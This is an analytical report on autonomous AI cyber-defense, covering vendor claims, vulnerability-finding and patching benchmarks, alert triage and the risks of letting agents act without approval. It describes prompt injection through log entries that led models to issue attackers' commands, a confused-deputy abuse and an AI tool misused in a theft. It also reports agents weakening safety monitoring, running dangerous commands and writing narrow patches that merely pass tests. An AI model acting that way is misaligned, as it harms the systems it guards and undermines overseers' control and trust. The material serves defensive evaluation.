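False-negative rate = real flaws dismissed / all real flaws

The case study doesn't report a false-negative rate or how many of the 2.5 million findings were real flaws, so the number Kai missed is unknown. Only 12,500 findings remained after Kai's filtering. If 15,000 were truly exploitable, Kai must have wrongly dismissed at least 2,500 of them, a false-negative rate of at least 17%. If only 5,000 were exploitable, the rate could be zero.

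General research on language models doesn't settle this either. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) found that every model tested overrated flaws more often than it underrated them, which is the safer mistake. But the most accurate model also underrated more flaws than the others, so higher overall accuracy doesn't guarantee fewer dangerous misses.

Kai's claim of saving 3 million hours a year is also hard to reproduce. At Bolzoni's rate of 10 to 20 findings per eight-hour day, or 24 to 48 minutes each, investigating all 2.5 million findings would take 1 to 2 million hours. Saving 3 million would require 72 minutes per finding. The total includes engineers' time as well as analysts', and the company may scan its images more than once a year, so 3 million isn't impossible. But that is the work of about 1,500 full-time employees, whom no company would have hired for this, so the actual saving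 is the time its staff used to spend on the few findings they investigated.

Kai also reports processing 250 million findings in 20 hours and eliminating 83% of them as benign. The total is believable, since Zafran estimates that a mid-sized company has roughly 100 million findings at any time, based on 100,000 machines and other assets with 1,000 findings each. Kai's speed was almost 3,500 findings per second. Even at one cent each, sending every finding to a model separately would cost $2.5 million, so the fixed layer probably grouped most of them first and the model judged far fewer cases. Grouping is sensible engineering, but it means one wrong judgment could dismiss the same flaw on thousands of machines.

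The remaining 17% comes to 42.5 million findings. According to the case study, Kai triggered automatic remediation for the exploitable ones, but the study doesn't give the number of exploitable findings or completed repairs. One update can close thousands of findings, so the number of repairs may be manageable.

A customer could estimate the missing false-negative rate by checking a random sample of dismissed findings, but this would be slow. If analysts checked 1,000 of the 2,487,500 findings that Kai dismissed and none was real, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of all the dismissed findings were real. That would still allow for almost 7,500 missed flaws, more than half the number of findings that Kai kept. To lower the limit to 100 missed flaws, the analysts would have to check about 75,000 findings, which would take at least 3,700 working days.

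Planting known flaws takes less work. If the customer hides 300 exploitable flaws among its images and the system keeps all of them, the false-negative rate for flaws of that kind is probably below 1%. The test works only if the planted flaws resemble real ones, so it should include awkward cases like the loan service, where the flaw matters only because of how the bank uses the library.

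## How well do AI systems find and fix flaws in tests and in use?

Sales claims for autonomous defense tend to lump together four separate tasks: finding flaws, judging which of them matter, writing correct fixes, and detecting and containing intruders. For example, finding the flaw in the bank's document library was a separate task from working out that only the loan service was exposed.

AI is now very good at finding flaws but less reliable at judging and fixing them. There is little public evidence on how well it handles intruders.

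### The AI Cyber Challenge

In its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested how well AI systems could both find and fix flaws. Seven teams reached the final, each with a system that had to work by itself. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), the teams could not touch their systems after installing them on the organizers' cloud. *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes the winning system, adds that the organizers blocked internet access except to approved language models and a few necessary resources.

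DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven competing systems together found 54 (86%) of the 63 flaws the organizers had planted in real open-source software, and patched 43. Because the flaws were new, a model couldn't recall a published fix. The article describes the 43 patched flaws as 68% of those identified, but 43 is 68% of the 63 planted and 80% of the 54 found. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% and patched 25%. The organizers checked the patches by hand after the contest, which makes the result more trustworthy than an automatic score. But the totals combine seven systems, and a customer would normally buy only one.

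The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied 11 patches for such flaws. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, all 11 were for Java programs. The teams patched none of the six real flaws they found in C programs.

Teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and spent about $152 per task. DARPA's presentation counts any scored success, such as proving that a flaw exists or supplying a patch, as a task, so $152 was not the price of finding and fixing a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched. One team working alone would have spent less, since the seven teams duplicated much of one another's work.

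Newer systems have since found far more flaws. After the contest, DARPA paid the finalists to try their systems on important real software, and those systems had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to the trade outlet Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026).

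### Thousands reported, hundreds fixed

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software, under a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organizations would join. Anthropic also uses its models to scan open-source software and publishes running totals for those scans.

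The November totals below come from the dashboard Anthropic (2026) maintains. For May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the numbers of reports and patches, and *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the number of candidates, which are possible flaws that may not have been checked.

| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
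| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by the maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. By November, maintainers had patched 12% of all the reported flaws.

Recent reports don't explain most of the gap, although software makers conventionally get 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May 22, more than five months earlier, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of the flaws reported by then. Anthropic may be missing some patches, because maintainers don't always announce that a change fixes a security flaw.

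Many confirmed flaws haven't reached a maintainer. Anthropic hired six outside security firms to check its models' findings, and by November they had confirmed 6,009 flaws. Anthropic had reported 1,862 findings through this process, which leaves up to about 4,100 confirmed flaws unreported, though other people had already reported some of these. It had also sent another 3,225 findings directly, without the same independent check. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". Several maintainers have asked it to slow down because they need more time to design patches.

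VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes and calls the program's record a "staggering failure". The German site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck counted only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered Anthropic. The higher number is the better measure of repair. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has a reason to attract attention, but Anthropic's own numbers support VulnCheck's broader complaint that fixes lag far behind discoveries.

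Organizations can fix flaws much faster in code they own. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which scans a company's code and proposes fixes. In its first three weeks, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says the pace was faster mainly because companies were fixing their own code, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers.

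The largest count comes from Glasswing's partners. In The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Anthropic reports at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, based on a survey of some of the partners. The company expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders can't check most of these flaws, and the figure doesn't measure how many were fixed.

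Wiz, which Google owns, gives a well-documented example of a quick fix. Wiz (2026) reports that its Red Agent examined public code belonging to Snowflake, a data storage company, under Snowflake's program for outside researchers. The agent found a flaw in an automated workflow that runs when someone posts an issue on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. The agent exploited the flaw to get a login token that gave it access to Snowflake's internal project records. The flaw had gone live on June 18, 2026. Wiz found and reported it on June 23, and Snowflake fixed it the same day.

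The agent found a flaw that GitHub's own security scan had missed when it examined the same workflow. Wiz says the agent worked without human intervention, but writes in the same account that "we crafted" the text that triggered the flaw, so it is unclear how much of the work people did. Wiz first suggested that GitHub's AI assistant had introduced the flaw. GitHub blamed human error, according to ITPro's *Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw*, and Wiz later wrote that it was unclear whether AI had helped with the change. One success chosen by the vendor can't show how often the agent finds nothing or raises a false alarm.

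### Real flaws and serious flaws

Anthropic's outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidate flaws and judged 94.2% of those to be real. Anthropic sends them the candidates that seem most serious first, so the rate may not hold for the rest.

A real flaw may also be unimportant. Anthropic counts a finding as valid even if the maintainers already knew about it or attackers can't normally reach the flawed code.

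The models do worse at judging severity. By May 2026, reviewers had checked 1,752 reported flaws that Mythos rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 were real, but agreed with the rating for only 1,094, or 62.4% of those checked. A security team that trusted the ratings would have treated more than a third of the findings as more urgent than they were. KIberblick cites a later comparison in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

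Maintainers can spend hours checking such reports. In May, Daniel Stenberg of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five "confirmed" Mythos findings. Hours of checking left one low-severity flaw.

Anthropic later began offering open-source projects a scanner that sends them reports no person has reviewed, if they agree to receive them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). According to VulnCheck, curl published 34 reports from the scanner. Its maintainers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had nine left to assess, so they had rejected 76% of those they had assessed. This doesn't contradict the 94.2%, because outside firms had not filtered these reports, maintainers apply a stricter test, and one project may be unusual. But the curl reports are a better guide to the work that unfiltered AI findings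 create.

VulnCheck also points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 publicly registered flaws that it credits to Anthropic, and questions whether such flaws are useful to attackers. The low count is weak evidence for that doubt. At the 0.8% rate that Rapid7 found for disclosed flaws in general, attackers would have exploited three or four, and chance could easily explain the difference. The flaws are also recent, and private reporting is meant to get them fixed before attackers can use them.

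These reviewers judged flaws in software. Kai's platform also has to determine whether a flaw matters on a particular company's network, and none of these figures measures that ability.

### How a bad patch passes a good test

A fix can stop a crash and still break something else, as happened with a patch for the programming language PHP. PHP's range() function produces a list running from one value to another. The call range(9.9, []), which passes a number and an empty list, crashed PHP because the code mistakenly treated both values as text.

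One plausible patch makes PHP report an error at that point unless both values are text. This stops the crash, and all PHP's existing tests still pass. But PHP is supposed to accept a number together with text, as in range(9.9, '0'), and convert the text to a number. The patch rejects that call, so a website that relied on it would stop working. PHP's developers instead corrected the condition that had confused the types and added a test for range(9.9, '0'). The first patch fails the new test, but an agent with only the old tests would have reported success.

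*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) collects 112 real bugs from 84 projects and checks each patch in four steps. The patched program must still build, run ten times on the input that caused the crash without crashing, pass the project's old tests, and pass the tests that the developers added with their own fix.

Researchers found that models often stop the crash but do much worse on the tests that developers added, and that newer models are only marginally better on those tests. Test conditions also affect scores. Telling an agent how to build and test the software raised its success at stopping crashes by about 20% for C and C++ programs. Some agents with web access looked up the bug and copied the published fix.

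A patch can also leave part of the flaw in place. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language. When a call contains 15 or more values, mruby is supposed to pack them into a single list before running it. A mistake in one part of the program left exactly 15 values unpacked in certain cases. A later part, written to handle a list, then read the wrong memory and crashed.

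The developers corrected the packing, while an AI agent added a check where the program had crashed. The check stopped the reported crash, but a similar operation elsewhere could still trigger the flaw. Some other inputs passed the check and silently produced wrong answers.

Shen and colleagues had seen agents do this often. On an older benchmark of 300 flaws, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of the tasks, but the benchmark checked only whether the original input still caused a crash. The researchers also found that about a quarter of the patches from three agents closely resembled the developers' published ones, so the models may have memorized the answers.

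PatchBench contains 213 harder tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. It moves old flaws into newer versions of the software and alters the surrounding code so that an agent can't reuse the published patch. It also selects flaws whose cause is away from where the program crashes. Each agent receives the code, the input that caused the crash and the tools to build the program.

To judge a patch, the researchers varied the crashing input and checked that no variation caused a memory error. They then ran harmless inputs and checked that the patched program gave the same output as a version with a correct fix, which they had checked by hand. The patch also had to pass the project's own tests. The table gives results for seven of the 11 agents. The security check is the test with varied inputs, and a task counts as solved only if the patch passed every check.

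| Agent and model | Stopped original crash | Passed security check | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis (first in DARPA's contest) | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| Buttercup (second in the contest) | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
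| RoboDuck (third in the contest) | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |

If a company had let Codex patch 100 such flaws and checked only whether the original crash still occurred, 97 would have looked fixed, but about 38 of those patches would have been wrong. In roughly half of such failures, Codex had added a narrow check near the crash, as in mruby. Buttercup once prevented a crash by deleting an entire feature.

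Most patches didn't introduce new memory errors on harmless inputs. They more often changed the program's output, such as a decoded value or the contents of a file, which a bank might find harder to notice than a crash.

The contest winners' scores were disappointing partly because their designers had built in fixed steps to help older, weaker models, and those steps now get in the way. Buttercup and RoboDuck did worse than Codex even when all three ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task lifted Codex's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%. All 11 agents failed on the same 67 tasks.

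The 59% would probably be higher for typical flaws, since Shen and colleagues chose difficult ones, and newer models may do better. But when they reviewed the accepted Codex patches by hand, they found that 7.1% still left part of the cause in place. OpenAI, whose model ranked first, helped fund the research, along with the US National Science Foundation and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Others can check the result using the published code and tasks.

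PatchBench's strictest check needs a correct fix to compare the patch against, and a company fixing a new flaw doesn't have one. The company can still compare the outputs of the old and patched programs on ordinary inputs, though a correct patch is sometimes meant to change the output.

A typical company fixes many software flaws without writing code, because the software maker supplies the patch. The benchmarks matter most for applications a company writes itself, where Kai proposes code changes for engineers to accept.

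### Spotting and stopping an intruder

A defender has to decide whether an alert is real, find out what the intruder has done, and cut off access without disrupting legitimate work. *OpenSec* (2026) cites a result of 94% precision for language models that classify alerts in controlled settings. Precision is the share of raised alarms that are real:

Precision = real attacks flagged / all alerts flagged

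Precision, the share of flagged alerts that are real attacks, depends heavily on how rare attacks are. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of real attacks and harmless alerts, and the software flags 94% of the attacks and 6% of the harmless alerts. Its precision is 94%. If the same software checks a bank's 10,000 daily alerts, of which 20 are real attacks, it will flag about 19 attacks and 599 harmless alerts, a precision of 3%. If it cut off a machine for every flag, it would interrupt about 600 harmless activities a day.

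*OpenSec* tests both how agents classify alerts and when they act. In one of its simulated incidents, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took containment measures at step four, before the attacker had moved to other machines. Claude Sonnet 4.5 investigated for 70% of the episode before acting. Acting early can save a network if the evidence is good, but an agent that always acts early will also score well on a test where every alert is an attack. Both models are now old, so the comparison is more useful for deciding what to test than for choosing which company's current model to buy.

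Other benchmarks test how well agents investigate attacks. *SIR-Bench* (2026) contains 794 cases based on 129 patterns from real incidents. The score depends on whether the agent discovers key findings that experts validated for the simulated attacks. Judging starts from the assumption that nothing happened, so an agent gets no credit for repeating the alert. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) asks agents questions whose answers require connecting evidence from different logs. A good score on either would show that an agent can reconstruct an attack, which is useful to an analyst, but not whether it would then disconnect the right machine, which a company also needs to know.

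Simulations provide some evidence on containment. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of research, describes a defense system built on a language model alone. Without retraining, it matched the best entry trained by trial and error in CAGE-2, a network-defense contest. But wrongly disconnecting a machine in a simulation only lowers a score, while on a real network it could stop payments for a day.

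Only about 2% of the papers in the same survey are about sorting alerts, yet *OpenSec* cites a count of more than 50 startups selling AI agents for security operations. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) attributes the shortage of research partly to a lack of data. Companies rarely share records of real incidents, and creating realistic ones takes expertise and equipment.

Reports from actual use are mostly anecdotes. Anthropic says Mythos helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account. It doesn't say what the bank's staff or existing fraud checks contributed, or how many legitimate transfers the model flagged.

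A trial could separate those contributions by giving all analysts the same incidents and randomly assigning half of the analysts an AI assistant. It should include harmless incidents and some that the assistant gets wrong, because otherwise analysts who accept every suggestion would appear both fast and accurate. Anthropic's outside reviewers provide some field data on experts checking AI's work, but Anthropic pays for their reviews and doesn't compare these reviewers with others who work without its models. The data also cover flaws in code, not intruders.

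### Fewer breaches?

Most of the tests above start with some of the work already done. PatchBench gives the agent a confirmed flaw, and *SIR-Bench* gives it an alert. In a company, errors accumulate from one step to the next. If a system were right nine times out of ten at each of three steps (finding, judging and fixing a flaw) and its errors were independent, it would handle only 73% of flaws correctly from start to finish.

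Nor does any public test measure whether organizations that use autonomous remediation suffer fewer breaches, which is what a CISO most needs to know. Serious breaches are rare enough that a convincing study would have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 95% level of confidence, it would need roughly this many companies in each group:

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

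Here p₁ is the share of companies breached in a year without the system, and p₂ is the share breached with it. Suppose p₁ is 5%. Verizon traced 31% of breaches to vulnerabilities, and a system that prevented all of those would lower the rate to about 3.5%. A study would need about 2,600 companies in each group to detect that drop. If the system prevented one breach in ten, the study would need about 28,000 in each.

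Better funding could explain any difference between customers and other companies, as it could for the survey's machine-led companies. Customers may also detect more of their breaches, which would make the product look less effective than it is.

A vendor could get useful results much sooner by measuring how quickly flaws are repaired instead of counting breaches. Kai could turn on Auto Remediation for a random half of a customer's machines and leave the other half to the usual process. After a few months, the customer could compare the two halves on how long flaws that attackers are known to use stayed open and how many outages the repairs caused. Faster repair wouldn't prove that fewer intruders got in, but if the automated half were no faster, the customer would have little reason to expect Auto Remediation to reduce breaches.

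## What can go wrong when a defense system acts without human approval?

A defense system that acts on its own can do more damage than the flaw or intruder it is responding to. It may make a bad change, follow instructions an attacker has hidden in its data, fall under an intruder's control, or go further than its owner intended.

### One update, millions of crashed machines

CrowdStrike sells security software that companies install on their computers to detect intruders. The software's sensor, which runs on each computer, regularly downloads descriptions of new attack techniques. Customers don't approve each download, since the aim is to recognize a new attack before it reaches them.

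CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company sent one of these updates to Windows machines "as part of regular operations" on July 19, 2024, at 04:09 UTC. The update crashed millions of them. The Hacker News (2024) traces the fault to a new kind of detection rule with 21 inputs. CrowdStrike's checking program approved the update on the assumption that the sensor would have all 21, but the sensor had fewer. When the sensor tried to read the last input, it read memory it shouldn't have and crashed Windows. SecurityWeek adds that CrowdStrike had no test for this case.

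CrowdStrike could stop sending the bad file, but a machine that crashes while starting can't download a good one, so staff had to repair many machines by hand. About 99% of the Windows sensors were back online by July 29, ten days after the faulty update, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

The outage shows how far one automatic change can reach when it goes everywhere at once, though no AI agent was involved. An agent that patches a bank's 40,000 machines has the same reach inside the bank, and if it wrote the fix itself, nobody else has run it. The PatchBench results suggest that such a fix can also pass the obvious test and still be wrong.

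### Hostile text in the logs

An attacker who can't get into a bank's network can still write text into its logs, because the server records the username when someone tries to log in, even if it's made up. An AI agent that later searches the log for attacks will read whatever the attacker typed. Security researchers call it prompt injection when an attacker words the text so that the AI treats it as an instruction.

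Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how well hostile text in log entries could mislead GPT-4o mini, a small and now outdated OpenAI model. The model had to label log entries as harmless or malicious, summarize them, and recommend a response. Each test used 200 artificial entries, and the researchers added hostile text to the 120 that recorded attacks. Crude orders to ignore earlier instructions never made the model label an attack harmless. Text that falsely claimed to come from the security team did so 68% of the time when the model had no protection.

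The researchers then tried three protections: marking the log text as untrusted, filtering out suspicious phrases, and restricting the model to a few fixed answers. Averaged over every task and type of text, the attacks' success rate fell from 26.6% without protection to 11.8% with restricted answers, the best of the three. That average understates the danger because it includes types of text that rarely or never worked, and a real attacker would use the ones that work. The most effective attack on summaries still succeeded 38% of the time, down from 96%. In those summaries, the model usually left the attack out or played it down rather than calling it harmless, so someone who reads only the summary can't tell that anything is missing or understated.

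GPT-4o mini could only write answers in that experiment. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models that could also issue commands to a cloud system, which is closer to autonomous defense. Shah hid commands in 32 realistic logs and reports and tested each model five times on each one. The test software intercepted every command the models issued. When their instructions allowed them to fix problems, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86.2% of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

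Attacks were much more likely to work when disguised. GPT-4o resisted one blatant attack in all five trials but followed one that looked like a routine repair step in all five. Microsoft's cloud filter for prompt injection caught only one of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none, although both detected the same text when Shah presented it outside a log.

Newer models may resist hijacking better, but resistance varies so widely between models that a customer needs to know which one a product uses. Kai uses both Sonnet and Opus models, and in Shah's test the larger Opus 4.6 was easier to hijack, issuing the planted command in 8.8% of trials. A vendor that switches models to save money could change this risk without the customer noticing.

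Telling the models to report problems rather than fix them brought every model except Llama below 2%. That is a good precaution for an agent that only investigates, but an autonomous defense system needs permission to make changes.

### The Binance theft

Thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29, 2026, after using one of the exchange's own AI tools against it. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the exchange's incident report. In June, an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September, they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and, after several interviews,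 sent a coding test that contained malware.

On October 20, the attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorizes transfers. Within four minutes, they had emptied five wallets of 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, and then moved on to bitcoin and others. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

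Constantin doesn't describe the AI tool's job or permissions, so it is unclear whether the attackers tricked it or used it as an employee would. Constantin also doesn't call it a defense system. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs a security company, argues that the tool was the only new element. The other steps, including the abuse of an overly broad permission to deploy software, needed no AI.

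The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies helped write, describes the "confused deputy" attack, in which someone with few permissions gets a trusted program with many permissions to act for them. In one example, a patching agent can write to any file on a company's machines. An insider asks it to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, and the company loses the records an investigator would need.

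Defense agents are attractive targets because their job requires powerful permissions. Kai's platform can disconnect machines and revoke credentials, so an intruder who controlled it could lock out the staff trying to stop a theft.

The Binance case also partly supports faster defense. The thieves emptied the XRP wallets in four minutes, too quickly for people to meet and approve a response. But they had already controlled the developers' systems for nine days, long enough for people to approve every step of a response if anyone had noticed. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, reports that Binance has since rebuilt systems and retired the affected engineers' credentials. Binance is also spending more on AI-enabled detection, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*.

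### Agents that overstep

An agent can go too far even when no attacker is involved. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its own agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. The joint guidance gives a simpler example of an agent that is told to keep a system running as much as possible. It turns off security updates because they require restarts, which makes the system easier to attack.

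Shah's experiment also included ten logs and reports with ordinary errors and no hostile text. Some described repairs that staff had already finished, to test whether a model would repeat them. Llama issued a dangerous command in 44% of these trials and Claude Opus 4.6 in 18%. Shah's software identified dangerous commands by matching patterns, so a few of these may have been sensible repairs. Still, a company that tests its agent only against attacks would miss the dangerous commands it issues in response to ordinary errors.

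### When to act without asking

The comparison between the costs of waiting and acting on the bank's loan service works for other fixes too. The system should act without approval when

daily chance of exploitation × days of delay avoided × loss from a breach > chance the fix breaks something × cost of the outage

Suppose attackers have a 0.05% chance each day of exploiting a flaw in an office server. Approval for a patch takes ten days, and a breach would cost $5 million. The expected cost of waiting is 0.05% × 10 × $5 million = $25,000. If the patch has a 2% chance of breaking the server and an outage would cost $200,000, the expected cost of acting is 2% × $200,000 = $4,000, so the system should act without waiting for approval.

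If the same flaw were in a controller at a chemical plant, an outage would cost $5 million. The expected cost of acting would rise to 2% × $5 million = $100,000, so the system should request human approval before acting.

Whether an agent should ask first depends heavily on how long approval takes. Each day of waiting costs $2,500 in both examples, so asking about the server is cheaper if someone can answer within 1.6 days. A company with a ten-day approval queue can therefore either shorten the queue or buy an agent that doesn't ask. Only the delay that approval causes should count, so skipping approval gains nothing if the controller can't restart until the plant's next shutdown anyway.

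Multiplying the daily chance by the number of days works only when the daily chance is small. At 20% a day, ten days would give 200%, which is impossible. The correct figure is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

The daily chance is also the hardest number to estimate. If it were 0.005% instead of 0.05%, waiting would cost $2,500, and the system should ask a human about the server too. An AI model shouldn't supply the estimate from logs alone, because an attacker who can write to the logs could mislead it into classifying a flaw as harmless or a fix as safe.

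Expected costs also don't show the risk of a disaster like the one CrowdStrike caused. Suppose the bank has 500 servers like the one in the example. Under the rule, the bank should patch each of them, but a patch that breaks one will probably break them all. Patching them together means a 2% chance of losing $100 million in one night, and a bank may reasonably refuse that risk even if patching costs less on average.

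### What each safeguard changes

A tested rollback, which restores the last working version, lowers the cost of an outage. If the server's $200,000 outage lasts four hours at $50,000 an hour, restoring the old version within 15 minutes cuts the cost to $12,500 and the expected cost of acting to $250. The rollback has to work on a machine that won't start, which was the problem after CrowdStrike's update. It can also do harm, since restoring yesterday's database erases today's payments. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate's guide for security teams, lists data rollback among the changes that need human approval.

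Gradual rollout also lowers the cost of an outage, but it slows patching. Suppose the bank patches 1% of its 40,000 machines immediately and reaches 10% after one day, 50% after two and all of them after three. The average machine waits 2.4 days, so the automatic fix avoids 7.6 days of delay instead of ten, and its benefit for a machine like the office server falls from $25,000 to about $19,000. In return, a fault that appears on the first day affects 400 machines instead of 40,000. A fault that appears only when payroll runs at the end of the month would go undetected through every stage.

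Limiting which machines an agent can change, and how quickly, caps the damage from a bad patch, hostile text or an intruder. Ordinary code might stop the agent from changing more than 50 machines an hour or from touching both of the bank's payment servers on the same day. But an agent that can disconnect only 50 machines an hour can't contain ransomware that spreads to 500 in that time, so someone on duty needs the power to raise the limit.

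Narrow, short-lived credentials don't make a patch any safer. They reduce a risk that the rule leaves out, because an agent with permission to act is dangerous even on days when it has nothing to fix:

Risk from the agent itself = chance that someone misuses it × harm its permissions allow

Narrow credentials reduce the harm, and credentials that expire within an hour reduce the chance that stolen ones still work. Short-lived credentials might only have slowed the Binance thieves, since intruders who control a developer's computer can often steal the next credential too. The joint guidance also recommends checking permissions each time an agent acts, not just when it starts, and preventing agents from changing their own permissions.

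Audit records help staff find the cause of a failure sooner, which shortens the outage, though they don't prevent the first failure. Over time, staff can also use the records to replace guesses in the rule with measured rates. If an agent has made 2,000 similar changes and broken something 12 times, the chance of breakage is about 0.6%, not the assumed 2%. The agent must not be able to edit the records. They should also show who asked for each action, because a hijacked agent's actions appear under its own trusted name.

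### What a model's explanation proves

About half of the CISOs in Kai's survey wanted auditability and explainability. Ordinary software produces an audit record by logging what the agent did, but an explanation is more text from the model that made the decision.

In Shah's test, Mistral's Devstral 2 model gave the explanation "The resolution is documented in the logs" for one of its actions. It then issued the attacker's command in all five trials. The explanation correctly identified the log as the source of the command, which would have helped an investigator find the hostile text. But it gave no reason to think the command was right, and it might have reassured a busy reviewer.

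A defense system can recognize an attack and still make a bad decision. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified one planted command as suspicious and removed the web address the command would have sent data to. It then issued the rest of the command, which would have changed a setting on a live system.

An explanation is useful when it points to something a person or program can check. Pandey and Bhujang recommend requiring a model to cite the log fields behind any verdict that an event is harmless, and allowing it to recommend inaction only when software can verify the evidence. For example, a program can test a model's claim that a machine has no internet connection.

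Even if the reason an agent gives is correct, it may not be the one that produced the decision. The company can test this by removing the cited evidence and rerunning the agent several times, because the same input can lead to different actions. If the agent still disconnects the machine every time, the cited evidence wasn't necessary to the decision. This test takes too long to run for every alert, but it is practical for a sample of decisions or after an accident.

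### Approval that becomes routine

Human approval protects a company only if the reviewer notices bad fixes. The decision rule assumes that they notice all of them. If they notice only some, asking is worthwhile when

share of bad fixes caught × chance the fix breaks something × cost of the outage > expected cost of waiting

For the plant controller, the approval step saves more than it costs only if reviewers catch more than a quarter of the bad fixes, because that share multiplied by $100,000 has to exceed $25,000. Even if they catch fewer, removing the step wouldn't make the fix any safer, and the plant would do better to speed up the review or block the dangerous traffic in the meantime.

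Reviewers are likely to miss more mistakes as the number of proposed changes grows. If an agent proposes 300 changes a day, a single reviewer who spends two minutes on each needs ten hours. Most will be fine, so the reviewer learns that clicking "yes" is nearly always right. The Australian Signals Directorate lists "oversight fatigue" and overreliance on AI among the risks but doesn't estimate how much they weaken reviews.

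A company can measure how often a reviewer catches bad proposals by mixing deliberately bad ones in with the real ones. Software blocks any of these test proposals that the reviewer approves. If the reviewer catches 12 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but with so few tests the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

Asking for approval less often also helps. Shah proposes letting agents read data freely, requiring approval for changes, and blocking the most dangerous commands outright, such as those that alter permissions. The remaining requests would be more likely to deserve attention.

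The joint guidance suggests that several agents could approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person could join them when the stakes are high. This works best if the agents make different mistakes. If hostile text fools each of two agents 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both approve a bad action 1% of the time. If both run on the same model and read the same log, they could both approve it close to 10% of the time.

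### What government agencies advise

The NSA (2026), the American signals intelligence agency, announced the joint guidance on April 30, and CISA followed a day later. The guidance covers AI agents in general. Its central advice is that organizations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give them broad or unrestricted access. It also advises that agents should stop and refer uncertain cases to people.

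According to Cybersecurity Dive, the guidance calls for human approval wherever a mistake would do serious damage, such as when resetting systems or deleting critical records. It also advises putting reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the guidance's advice to start with clearly defined low-risk tasks and expand from there.

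Taken literally, this would rule out much of what Kai sells. Changing the software on a bank's payment servers is neither low-risk nor non-sensitive.

The Australian guide for security teams allows more autonomy. AI could carry out several prepared response plans at once, at machine speed, while people oversee the highest-impact decisions. The guide says autonomous actions should be narrow in scope, reversible and approved in advance. But it also calls for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions", which would seem to include disconnecting a machine or installing a patch, since both change the machine's state.

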